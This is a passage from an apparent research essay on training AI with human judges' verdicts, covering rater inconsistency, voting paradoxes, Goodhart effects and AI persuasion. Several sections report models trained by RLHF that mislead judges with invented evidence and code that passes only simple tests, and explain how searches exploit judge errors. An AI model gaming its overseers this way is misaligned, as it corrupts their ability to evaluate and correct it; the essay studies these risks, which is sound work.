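Moral facts independent of everyone would settle such cases, if such facts exist and we could find them. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss debunking arguments, which start from the claim that evolution shaped our moral attitudes for reasons unrelated to their truth. They observe that these arguments support drastic revisions to human values. An AI that accepted such an argument might abandon the values its judges had approved. If moral facts exist and the argument is sound, the AI may have corrected its judges' error, but if the judges' considered approval defines what is good, the AI has become misaligned. The philosopher Sharon Street, in a passage quoted in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), considers communities that use the word "good" for different things. She denies that any standard independent of everyone's evaluative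 attitudes determines whose use is right.

This dispute affects developers even if they don't resolve it. Wei Dai warned in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* that a design which assumes the wrong theory of value could be disastrous. If there are objective moral truths, aligning AI with human values misses the point, but an AI built to search for such truths would be dangerous if there are none. He also argued that if noncognitivism is true, meaning that moral statements do not describe facts, then people can't be wrong about their values. That doesn't follow, because noncognitivists can use the quasi-realist account of error, which covers most of the cases a developer would care about. He is still right that designers should explain, for each theory that people seriously hold, why their scheme would lead to an acceptable result if that theory were true.

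*Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* reports the more relaxed view that an aligned AI at least as good as we are at philosophy could do this thinking for us. But developers who trained the AI on a judge's approval would need some reason to believe that it had learned to reason well about values, and not just in ways the judge finds convincing.

### What idealizing changes

If a verdict measures something, idealizing the judge is like repairing an instrument. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, made this comparison to argue against theories that define value by idealized desires. As Sobel recounts the argument, it makes sense to charge your watch's battery and clean its mechanism because the time does not depend on your watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a run-down watch would still be right, and this reason for repairing it would disappear. Enoch concluded that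 people who idealize desires either believe in an independent truth or are adjusting their definition until it produces answers they already like. He allowed that a theory openly meant to revise our ordinary idea of value could avoid the objection.

Sobel replied that there is an independent fact to get right, but it is a fact about the option, not about its value. Someone trying to find out which ice cream they like best may cleanse their palate between flavours, vary the order, and taste when equally hungry. They can do all this without knowing the winner in advance. The precautions ensure that they respond to the flavour itself and not to traces of toothpaste. In Sobel's view, a desire that rests on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing as it is. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

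For training, Sobel's reply supports some idealizations much better than others. It gives developers a reason to tell the pension judge what life at 67 is like for a builder, and to vary the order in which she sees the options. It gives them less reason to make her impartial, or more like the person she wishes she were. Those changes may be desirable, but they change both which facts she responds to and how she responds to them.

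Developers who treat the verdict as a measurement can compare such changes by testing judges on questions with known answers and keeping whatever reduces error. This calibration works for the part of the reform that concerns the fund's accounts. Where the verdict defines the answer, developers have no error to reduce until they choose an idealization, and a different choice gives the system a different target. They can then use real judges to estimate what the idealized judge would say, but they can't use that estimate to check whether they chose the right idealized judge. Mathematical models of debate between AI systems avoid this choice by assuming a human oracle, a black box that returns a human's answer to any question.

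Suppose half the judges spend a year working on a building site before they assess the reform, and the other half spend the year studying public finance. If fairness is a fact independent of their verdicts, pooling the verdicts may cancel some of their errors. But if informed approval defines fairness, both groups may be right by their own definitions, and the pooled verdict adds a third definition.

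## Inconsistent verdicts

Training needs a single answer to each question, whether the judge's verdicts measure what is right or define it. Suppose she judges the pension reform fair on Monday and unfair on Friday, having learned nothing in between. At least one verdict is wrong if her verdicts measure fairness, and the reform is both fair and unfair if they define it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list context-sensitive judgement and contested values among five bottlenecks in the human supervision of AI.

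### Four kinds of inconsistency

A judge's answers may vary at random, because her attention wanders or the options are nearly tied. They may depend on order or wording, so that she reliably gives one answer when she sees option A first and another when she sees B first. Her preferences may be cyclic, meaning she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Judges may also disagree with one another, even if each is consistent.

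Better conditions could plausibly remove most random variation, since rest and repetition both reduce it. Dependence on order or wording also seems correctable, because a judge who knows that the order is irrelevant can try to ignore it, though the evidence from experts is discouraging. A judge can break a cycle by giving up one of her three preferences, as Michael Smith's fully rational self, whose desires no longer conflict, would have done. But each way of breaking the cycle ranks a different option first, and consistency alone gives no reason to choose one over another.

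Some disagreement between people comes from ignorance, and sharing information removes it. Some comes from reading the question differently, and clearer instructions could fix that. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which raters may take to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Differences in values are harder to remove. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) predicts that people will still disagree at reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgements fit together and further thought changes neither.

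### Philosophers and the order of questions

Professional philosophers come closer than most people to the careful judge developers hope for, because they have training in argument and many have thought for years about the cases psychologists use. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in varying order. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it by pushing a heavy man into its path. People who saw Push first tended to rate the two acts alike, while those who saw Switch first more often accepted flipping the switch but condemned the push. The effect was about as large in philosophers as in the comparison groups.

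The order of the dilemmas also seemed to influence which principles the philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of dilemmas to favour the same conclusion, the figures were 70% and 28%.

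Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce the effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing it. This half took about twice as long to answer as the rest. Across all participants, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did so when Push came first. Neither philosophical training nor the instruction to reflect made this shift detectably smaller. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases shifted about as much as the others.

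Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a safe programme and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. For a disease expected to kill 800 people, the safe programme was described as either saving 200 or letting 600 die, which are the same outcome. In problems like this, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of lives saved, and 79% when they were worded in terms of deaths.

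The effect of order on principles did not replicate. In the second study, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or a similar case first. So there is good evidence that order changes verdicts about cases, but much weaker evidence that it changes the principles people accept. Fifteen seconds to think is also a very mild idealization, so we can infer little from these results about a judge who has a year.

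Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a later preregistered experiment on five framing effects, with results a little more favorable to philosophers. Whether an act was described as saving five swimmers or as killing a fisherman significantly affected the judgments of laypeople but not those of moral philosophers. Describing outcomes in terms of people saved or people dying still affected both groups, and across all five scenarios the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can tell without empirical research where expertise will help.

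### Defending a verdict one never gave

People will sometimes explain a verdict they never gave, so asking judges to explain their verdicts is an imperfect safeguard. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to agree that they should be permitted to. When the researchers asked participants to read out their answers and explain them, some explained the reversed answers as their own.

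Participants noticed the reversal at the time in only 41% of cases. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. They noticed more reversals when their views were strong, but still missed 31% even when their original rating was at the very end of the scale. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

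Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with AI answers. Fifty online participants chose the better of two answers and then justified their choices. Four times per person, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. However, the page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen, and they probably missed some swaps because they had forgotten.

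Because of choice blindness, a fluent justification is poor evidence that a judge holds the view she is justifying. But choice blindness doesn't show that people would choose differently if asked again. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found that Argentine participants were less confident in reversed answers even when they didn't notice the reversal, which suggests that some trace of the original opinion survived.

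### How often raters agree

Asking people the same question twice tests consistency more directly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, where choosing at random would give 50%. They chose the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

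We can convert these figures into a rough measure of each rater's reliability. Suppose every comparison has a usual answer, which the rater gives with probability p each time, independently. Two answers then match with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

A match rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, and the 59% rate for slight preferences corresponds to p ≈ 0.7. The sample is small, so the 68% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

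People agreed even less often in the comparisons Wu used. His participants chose the same answer as the existing label in a public dataset 56% of the time. Wu cites 63% agreement between that dataset's researchers and the raters they had hired.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-contradictions in two datasets of numerical ratings. One rater scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the AI offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, though the requests differed only in technical phrasing. The researchers' broadest measure of inconsistency was a difference of at least 15 points between paired scores, which they found in 20% of pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. The 36% is misleading as a measure of error because the researchers classified most of the paired requests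 in that dataset as different in meaning. Among requests that meant the same, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

These raters are ordinary people doing paid or volunteer work, so their inconsistency is by itself weak evidence about an idealized judge. But it matters which part of that inconsistency would disappear under better conditions. If the errors are random, developers can average them out by collecting more answers, from either new raters or the same ones.

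### What averaging repairs

Suppose 25 judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(25, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3²⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 13 to 25,

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 25. The sum is about 98%. Mediocre judges can therefore supply an excellent signal if their mistakes are independent.

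Now suppose the judges share a bias that makes all of them wrong on 5% of questions, while the rest of the calculation stays the same. The majority is right on 0.95 × 98%, or about 93%, of all questions. Adding judges can raise this to 95% but no further, because the added judges share the bias. Voting can even lower accuracy: if each judge is right only 40% of the time on some class of questions, a majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time.

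Such errors are especially dangerous in training, because the system can learn to produce the behaviour that judges reliably misjudge. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats systematic human error in training signals as a central problem. It lists pooling raters and weighting their answers by confidence as possible remedies to test. Another open question in the agenda is whether giving raters more time would help overall, since slower raters produce less training data. Proofs about debate between AI systems can still hold when the judge gets a fraction of answers wrong, but training may steer a system towards the questions in that fraction.

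Some evidence suggests that raters' errors lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters scored requests about 13 points lower for harmfulness, on average, than more consistent ones. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The choice of raters therefore matters, but these results don't show that the consistent raters are right. Someone who gives every request the maximum score is perfectly consistent, so the measure may favour severe raters.

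Wu also deliberately reversed labels to test how different kinds of error affect a reward model. Reversing 10% of them at random reduced the model's accuracy on pairs of answers by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% nearly destroyed the signal when the reversed labels were on the closest comparisons, but left it largely intact when they were on the clearest ones. People's repeated ratings in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were also least consistent on close comparisons.

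### Separating preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a developer cannot learn people's systematic errors from their behaviour alone in order to subtract them. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees at most the policy π, which is what the person does in every situation. Any pair of p and R with p(R) = π fits the observations perfectly.

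For every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, because we can always choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. Consider a philosopher who condemns flipping the switch only after she has seen Push. She may want to judge the act on its merits and be misled by the order. She may want her verdict to depend on the order, and pursue that without error. Or she may want the opposite of what she appears to want, and always choose the worst option by her own standards. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, including what she would say if we asked her which is true, so we can't tell them apart by watching her for longer or by asking her.

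Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that this makes matters worse. The explanation on which she wants exactly what she does needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation has to describe her wants and her biases separately, so they expect it to be longer. Turning everything upside down costs almost nothing. If we define −p as the planner that treats any reward function as its negative, then

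(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

and the reversed pair fits just as well as the original. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and nobody has defined exactly which languages are reasonable.

Whatever policy an AI follows, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Without further assumptions, the AI can't rule out that the person actually has that reward function.

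### Majorities that go round in circles

A group can be inconsistent even when each member is perfectly consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed how. Suppose three judges rank three plans:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever plan the group picks, a majority prefers another. A single judge can have the same cycle if the three rankings are by cost, speed and safety, and the judge prefers whichever plan wins on two of the three.

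A reward model assigns one number to each plan, so it cannot represent a cycle. When the training data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, the formula Christiano and colleagues used gives the plans equal rewards. If the developers collect only the comparisons of A with B and B with C, the fitted reward for A is ln 2 above B's, and B's is ln 2 above C's. The model then predicts that judges will prefer A to C 80% of the time, but only one of the three does.

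The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a better voting rule cannot remove the difficulty altogether. Suppose a group has at least two members and at least three options, and a rule turns any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. We would like the group to prefer X to Y whenever every member does, and its ranking of X and Y to depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow showed that a rule can meet both conditions only if it is a dictatorship, in which the group ranking follows one member's strict preferences whatever the others think.

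Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. If judges also say how strongly they prefer each option, averaging their scores can avoid it, but only if an 80 from one judge means the same as an 80 from another. This is a strong assumption, since even a single rater can give the same greeting both 10 and 100. Majority voting also avoids cycles on some questions. For example, if an odd number of judges compare retirement ages from 65 to 68, and each prefers ages closer to a personal ideal, the majority preferences never form a cycle.

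### Training with inconsistent judges

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning what people want is possible only with normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's wants or errors that observation cannot supply. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share many such assumptions. The formula behind reward models relies on the assumption that mistakes become rarer as the difference in value grows. A developer could add the assumption that order is irrelevant, then show judges each pair in both orders and average the results.

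Someone still has to decide which influences count as errors. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and read a stated number of deaths as a minimum too. It could then be rational to gamble only when the outcomes are described as deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the effect should be just as strong in the second problem people see, but it was weaker there. Experiments can test explanations like Mandel's, but a developer can't use them to determine whether a morally contested influence, such as the physical contact in Push, is a bias to remove or a value to keep.

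Developers can also restrict the training signal to questions that judges answer consistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does this by testing models only on comparisons in which people rated one answer much better. Ghafouri and colleagues propose excluding answers that fail repeated tests and giving less weight to doubtful ones. They acknowledge that repeating every question is expensive, but argue that repeating a small sample would still be informative. Such tests have to measure stability directly, because the philosophers' own reports of stable opinions were poor evidence of it. They also miss errors that the judge makes every time. And a system trained only on clear cases must still act in unclear ones, where its training signal provides no guidance.

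For those cases, Irving and Askell suggest that an aligned AI should recognise the disagreement and choose an action that is reasonable under every view. If there is none, it can ask for more human deliberation or do nothing. In training, this would mean giving equal scores to outcomes on which good judges differ, as the reward model already does with a complete cycle. Equal scores work well when all the judges find all the options acceptable, as with three decent pension plans, but badly for Push. Some judges think pushing saves lives and others think it is murder, so scoring it the same as not pushing contradicts both views. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the dispute either, since letting the five people die is one of the two options the judges disagree about.

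## Persuasion by arguments better than the judge can assess

Collecting more verdicts removes a judge's random errors if those errors don't affect which outputs she sees. During training they do, because training makes highly rated outputs more common, whether they are good or merely overrated. An *attack* on a judge is an input that reliably makes an otherwise sound judge decide badly. A search for high ratings can find attacks even if nobody is trying to deceive the judge.

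### How selection picks out errors

Let V be the true value of an output and E the judge's error about it, so that her verdict is

U = V + E.

Suppose V and E are independent and standard normal, so each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge is then right on average about an output picked at random. Now suppose a procedure picks the output with the highest verdict out of a million. The highest of a million draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The verdict U has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's verdict is about 6.9. Half of that is value and half is error, about 3.4 each, even though the judge has no bias towards any kind of output. The most valuable of the million outputs was worth about 4.9.

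If the errors have k times the standard deviation of the values, the winner's expected value is

4.9 / √(1 + k²),

and its expected error is k² times as large. With k = 3, the winner has about 1.5 of value and 14 of error. Searching a billion outputs instead of a million raises these figures to about 1.9 and 17. The extra search improves the output a little, but nine-tenths of the rise in the verdict is error.

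An idealized judge would presumably make smaller errors, which helps a great deal. With k = 1/3, the winner has about 4.6 of value and 0.5 of error. But this calculation assumes that very large errors are as rare as the bell curve implies.

### When a few errors are enormous

Suppose instead that the judge usually overrates outputs slightly, but overrates one in 100 by more than 10, one in 10,000 by more than 100, and in general one in x² by more than x. Among a million outputs, the largest error is typically about 1,200, and the next largest is usually hundreds of points lower. The outputs' values hardly affect which one gets the highest rating, because nearly all of them lie between −5 and 5. The top-rated output is almost always the one the judge overrates most. Its expected value is about 0.003, so the search has achieved almost nothing.

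The errors in this example are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the result is general. If error is independent of value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of value, the outputs with the very highest verdicts are no better on average than outputs picked at random. If error is independent of value and has a sufficiently light tail, and value has no upper limit, harder selection raises the expected value without limit.

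Light-tailed errors are not enough unless they are also independent of the output's value. In an example adapted from the paper, the judge is exactly right about every output whose value is below −1 or above 1, and makes normally distributed errors with standard deviation 2 about the mediocre outputs in between. She is unbiased at every level of value. But among a million outputs, the highest verdict is about 10 and goes to a mediocre output, because she never overrates the excellent ones. The researchers acknowledge that independence is doubtful in practice.

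One study examined the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores seemed light-tailed, which suggests that the models' errors were too. This may not hold for human judges, whose errors nobody has measured in this way.

### Human counterparts of adversarial examples

Image classifiers offer one reason to expect some very large errors from the judge. A change that a person would barely notice can make a classifier confidently mislabel a picture, and researchers find such *adversarial examples* by searching for them. Wei Dai had thought of people's misjudgements as similar to software bugs, which appear in rare cases, but in 2018 he compared human values with these classifiers and came to expect bad judgement almost everywhere outside familiar situations.

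He raised two problems. One is that well-meaning AIs could corrupt human values by accident. They could give people so much power, or such unfamiliar choices, that moral development couldn't keep up. They could also invent pleasures that parts of human motivation can't resist, like much stronger versions of video games or social media. An AI that tries to find out what people like most is in effect searching for such things. If people ask it for moral arguments, it may find some that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Caution doesn't easily solve this problem, since an AI that avoids influencing its user may be unable to ask for guidance, and so may be unable to decide.

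The other problem is deliberate manipulation by AIs that serve someone else. The attacker can easily measure its success by checking whether the person has accepted the new values or begun to act to the attacker's advantage. The defender has no comparable test for distinguishing manipulation from useful information. People could block all outside messages, including those from other people, who might be repeating what an AI told them. But Wei Dai thought this would badly damage their moral development.

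The same imbalance exists when honest developers train a system on a judge's approval. They can easily record whether she approved and use that to adjust the system, but they have no such record of whether she approved for good reasons.

In the discussion that followed, one participant thought the comparison with classifiers was weaker than it seemed. Classifiers fail on pictures very close to those they trained on, whereas explicit reasoning has worked in environments far from those humans evolved in. Wei Dai replied that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and discussion with friendly people, but that it often goes wrong before then, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever get there. He also thought that explicit reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples, which are persuasive but wrong arguments, and the participant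 agreed on balance. The past success of reasoning is weaker evidence than it appears, because people have rarely faced arguments that a powerful search had selected for their effect on the listener.

Wei Dai suggested that intuition and reasoning can check each other, although both can be wrong in the same direction. He thought this check might often protect people from manipulation by other people, though he counted Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults among its possible failures. His main doubt was whether it would withstand much stronger optimization. If a judge withholds approval whenever her intuition and reasoning conflict, training will favour outputs that satisfy both, including any that mislead both. Similarly, combining several machine learning classifiers mostly fails to stop adversarial examples, because an image that fools one often fools the others. However, intuition and reasoning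 may differ from each other more than those classifiers do.

Another commenter argued that the problem is hopeless if people can never recognise the situations in which their values misfire, and that they are immune to it if they can. But a judge may miss an error at the time and recognise it a month later, or after someone has pointed it out. An idealized judge with time and help would therefore resist some attacks that work on a hurried one, but not necessarily all, since time and help also expose her to more arguments.

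### How well current systems persuade

There is now good evidence that AI systems can change people's minds more effectively than skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

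The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Coaching did not significantly improve their results, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

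The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters, so limiting what judges see may help protect them.

Persuasion depended more on the number of factual claims than on their truth. The average number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Rewarding a system for persuasion in this setting would therefore put little pressure on it to be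 accurate.

The last experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation. Waiting before giving a verdict might therefore protect a judge from much of the influence of a single conversation, though the benefit of hearing a good argument could fade too.

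These results don't show how often an idealized judge would err. The participants were online volunteers whose conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes, with no opponent to point out the AI's false claims. The policy questions also have no agreed answers, so someone who moved 13 points towards a proposal may have been misled or may have learned something. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who already knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Years of study might make a larger difference, but the experiments didn't test this.

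### Training that made wrong answers convincing

An experiment needs questions with known answers to show that training itself leads judges into error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used questions about long stories and programming problems. They hired 35 people to judge answers about the stories, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges assessed outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, without knowing which were which.

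Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, depending on the task and the reward model, but correctness hardly changed. In one version of the story task, judges accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. For programs, that rate rose by 18 points. Some trained models defended wrong answers with invented evidence, and others wrote programs that passed the simple tests judges tended to run but failed harder ones.

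Later work casts serious doubt on how typical this result is. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that more than 85% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story text, so it couldn't check answers and could only reward arguments that sounded right. When they re-ran one version of the story task with a newer model, and gave both the model and the reward model the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the misleading pattern disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

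In a response published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defended their setup by arguing that many developers have to shorten texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates real judges who have no time to check long documents. The second argument reasonably describes hurried judges, but it makes the experiment a poor guide to judges in general. The two sets of results suggest that training favours correct answers when the judge can check them, and answers that sound correct when she can't. An idealized judge can check more than a hurried one, so the danger lies in the questions that even she can't check.

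### Limiting the search

If choosing the output a judge rates highest exploits the judge's errors, developers could select less aggressively. A *quantilizer* takes outputs from a base distribution, such as those of a system that imitates people, ranks them by the judge's verdict, and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 1%. With a 1% cutoff, no output can be more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the base system produces a certain attack once in a million outputs, the quantilizer produces it at most once in 10,000.

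The earlier examples show how much value this costs:

| The judge's errors | Best of a million: value | Best of a million: error | Random pick from top 1%: value | Random pick from top 1%: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, as spread out as value | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Normal, three times as spread out | 1.5 | 14 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.003 | typically 1,200 | 0.2 | 20 |

With normal errors, the quantilizer loses nearly half of the value. With heavy-tailed errors, it does better than the full search, though neither achieves much. The guarantee also depends on attacks being rare in the base distribution. If 1% of the base system's outputs are persuasive falsehoods that the judge rates above everything else, the quantilizer produces only those falsehoods. Choosing from a smaller top fraction makes the system more capable, but each tenfold reduction can raise the risk of an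 attack up to tenfold.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually limits the search with a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives output x, and P(x) is the probability that the trained model gives it. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Take the judge who overrates one output in x² by more than x. A model that produces outputs with errors above 10,000 in 1% of cases, and otherwise behaves like the original, raises the average verdict by about 200 at a KL divergence of about 0.13. A model that produces errors above a million in only one case in 10,000 raises the average verdict by the same amount, but its KL divergence is about 0.002. By making the errors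 rarer and larger, training can keep the high average verdict while the penalty shrinks towards zero. Nearly all the outputs are the same as before, so their average value hardly changes.

Kwa and colleagues point out that training won't necessarily find these models, since others also score well. Limiting the judge's scores would rule them out. If she can only give scores from 0 to 100, she can't overrate anything by a million. But limited scores can hide real differences. For example, a system that trades shares would have no reason to prefer a moderate loss to a ruinous one if both got the same score.

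Christiano thought such limits might help but would not remove the need to fix the judge's weaknesses. Searching many actions for the highest-scoring one is effective, and developers who give it up may fall behind those who don't. Wei Dai replied that the judge could search more safely than a training procedure can, because she knows the particular situation and can decide how many options to consider and which to avoid. This helps only if she knows which kinds of options are likely to mislead her.

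### Building a system that does not aim at the verdict

Making the judge harder to fool may have limits too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems will remain open to adversarial attack. It favours research on "fault tolerant" methods, which would keep AI systems aligned even if some components are vulnerable.

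Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that developers should not build an agent to maximize a grader's verdict. He considered designs with an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader's score is a smart person's best guess at how many diamonds a plan would produce. An actor that perfectly pursues high scores aims for high guesses rather than diamonds, so a plan that fools the person serves its goal as well as one that works. A grader who cares deeply about diamonds doesn't solve the problem, because the actor still searches for plans that the grader overrates.

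Turner contrasted this actor with an agent that values diamonds themselves. The difference is like that between wanting to have fun and wanting to rate one's plans as fun. Someone who wants to have fun would reject a plan they expect to trick them into a high rating, while someone who only wants high ratings would accept it. The agent that values diamonds still has to evaluate plans, and may do so imperfectly, but it has no reason to look for plans that exploit its mistakes.

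Critics answered that developers will probably want systems that search for high-scoring plans, because such searches are powerful, so someone has to make those systems safe. Turner replied that he objected only to certain designs, such as those that optimize a grader's output, not to planning itself. Another critic pointed out that his alternative replaces the danger that the agent tricks its evaluator with the danger that the agent's values differ from the intended ones. To choose between the designs, we have to compare the two dangers. The agent would also decide for itself which plans count as tricks, and might think a plan is clever when its programmers would call it an exploit.

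Turner's argument does lower the standard the judge has to meet. If the finished system is not trying to maximize her verdict, she doesn't have to be right about every plan that a superhuman search could find. Her verdicts on the training cases only have to be good enough to give the system the right values. But training still rewards whatever she overrates in those cases, and developers would need a way to tell whether the system had learned to value diamonds or high ratings. They couldn't tell from its behaviour in the training cases she judges correctly, because both aims would lead to the same plans.

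## Whether judgement settles under reflection

An attack on a judge moves her away from the verdict she would have reached by careful reflection. This description and the argument for training on an idealized judge's verdicts both assume that careful reflection would lead the judge to one verdict, rather than to several or none.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers often describe the end of reflection as *reflective equilibrium*, a term John Rawls popularized in the 1970s. A person begins with judgements about particular cases and some general principles. When a judgement conflicts with a principle, she gives up the one she is less sure of, or amends both, and carries on until further thought changes neither. The pension judge may believe that everyone should retire at the same age, and also that a builder with a ruined back shouldn't have to work until 68. If she allows an exception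 for heavy manual work, she has to decide whether nurses qualify, and that may make her reconsider the principle.

The hope is that a judge with enough time would reach such a state, and that her verdicts there could serve as the standard for training. This requires three separate things:

1. Her reflection stops somewhere.
2. It stops at the same place whatever order she meets the arguments in.
3. Different people stop at the same place.

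If reflection never ends, the verdict depends on when someone interrupts it. If the order in which the judge reads the material affects the verdict, the result depends on who chose that order. And if different people reach different verdicts, developers have to choose among them or find a way to combine them.

### One judge, two orders, two conclusions

Suppose the judge puts the odds that raising the retirement age to 68 for everyone is fair at 1:1. Argument A is that a public pension should apply the same rule to everyone. Argument B is that it should give everyone the same number of healthy years in retirement, and builders would get fewer. At full weight, A multiplies the odds by four and B divides them by four. If she gives both full weight, she ends at 1:1 whichever she hears first.

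Now suppose an argument against her current view changes the odds by a factor of only two. If she hears A first, the odds rise to 4:1, B then halves them to 2:1, and she concludes that the reform is fair. If she hears B first, the odds fall to 1:4, A then doubles them to 1:2, and she concludes that it is unfair.

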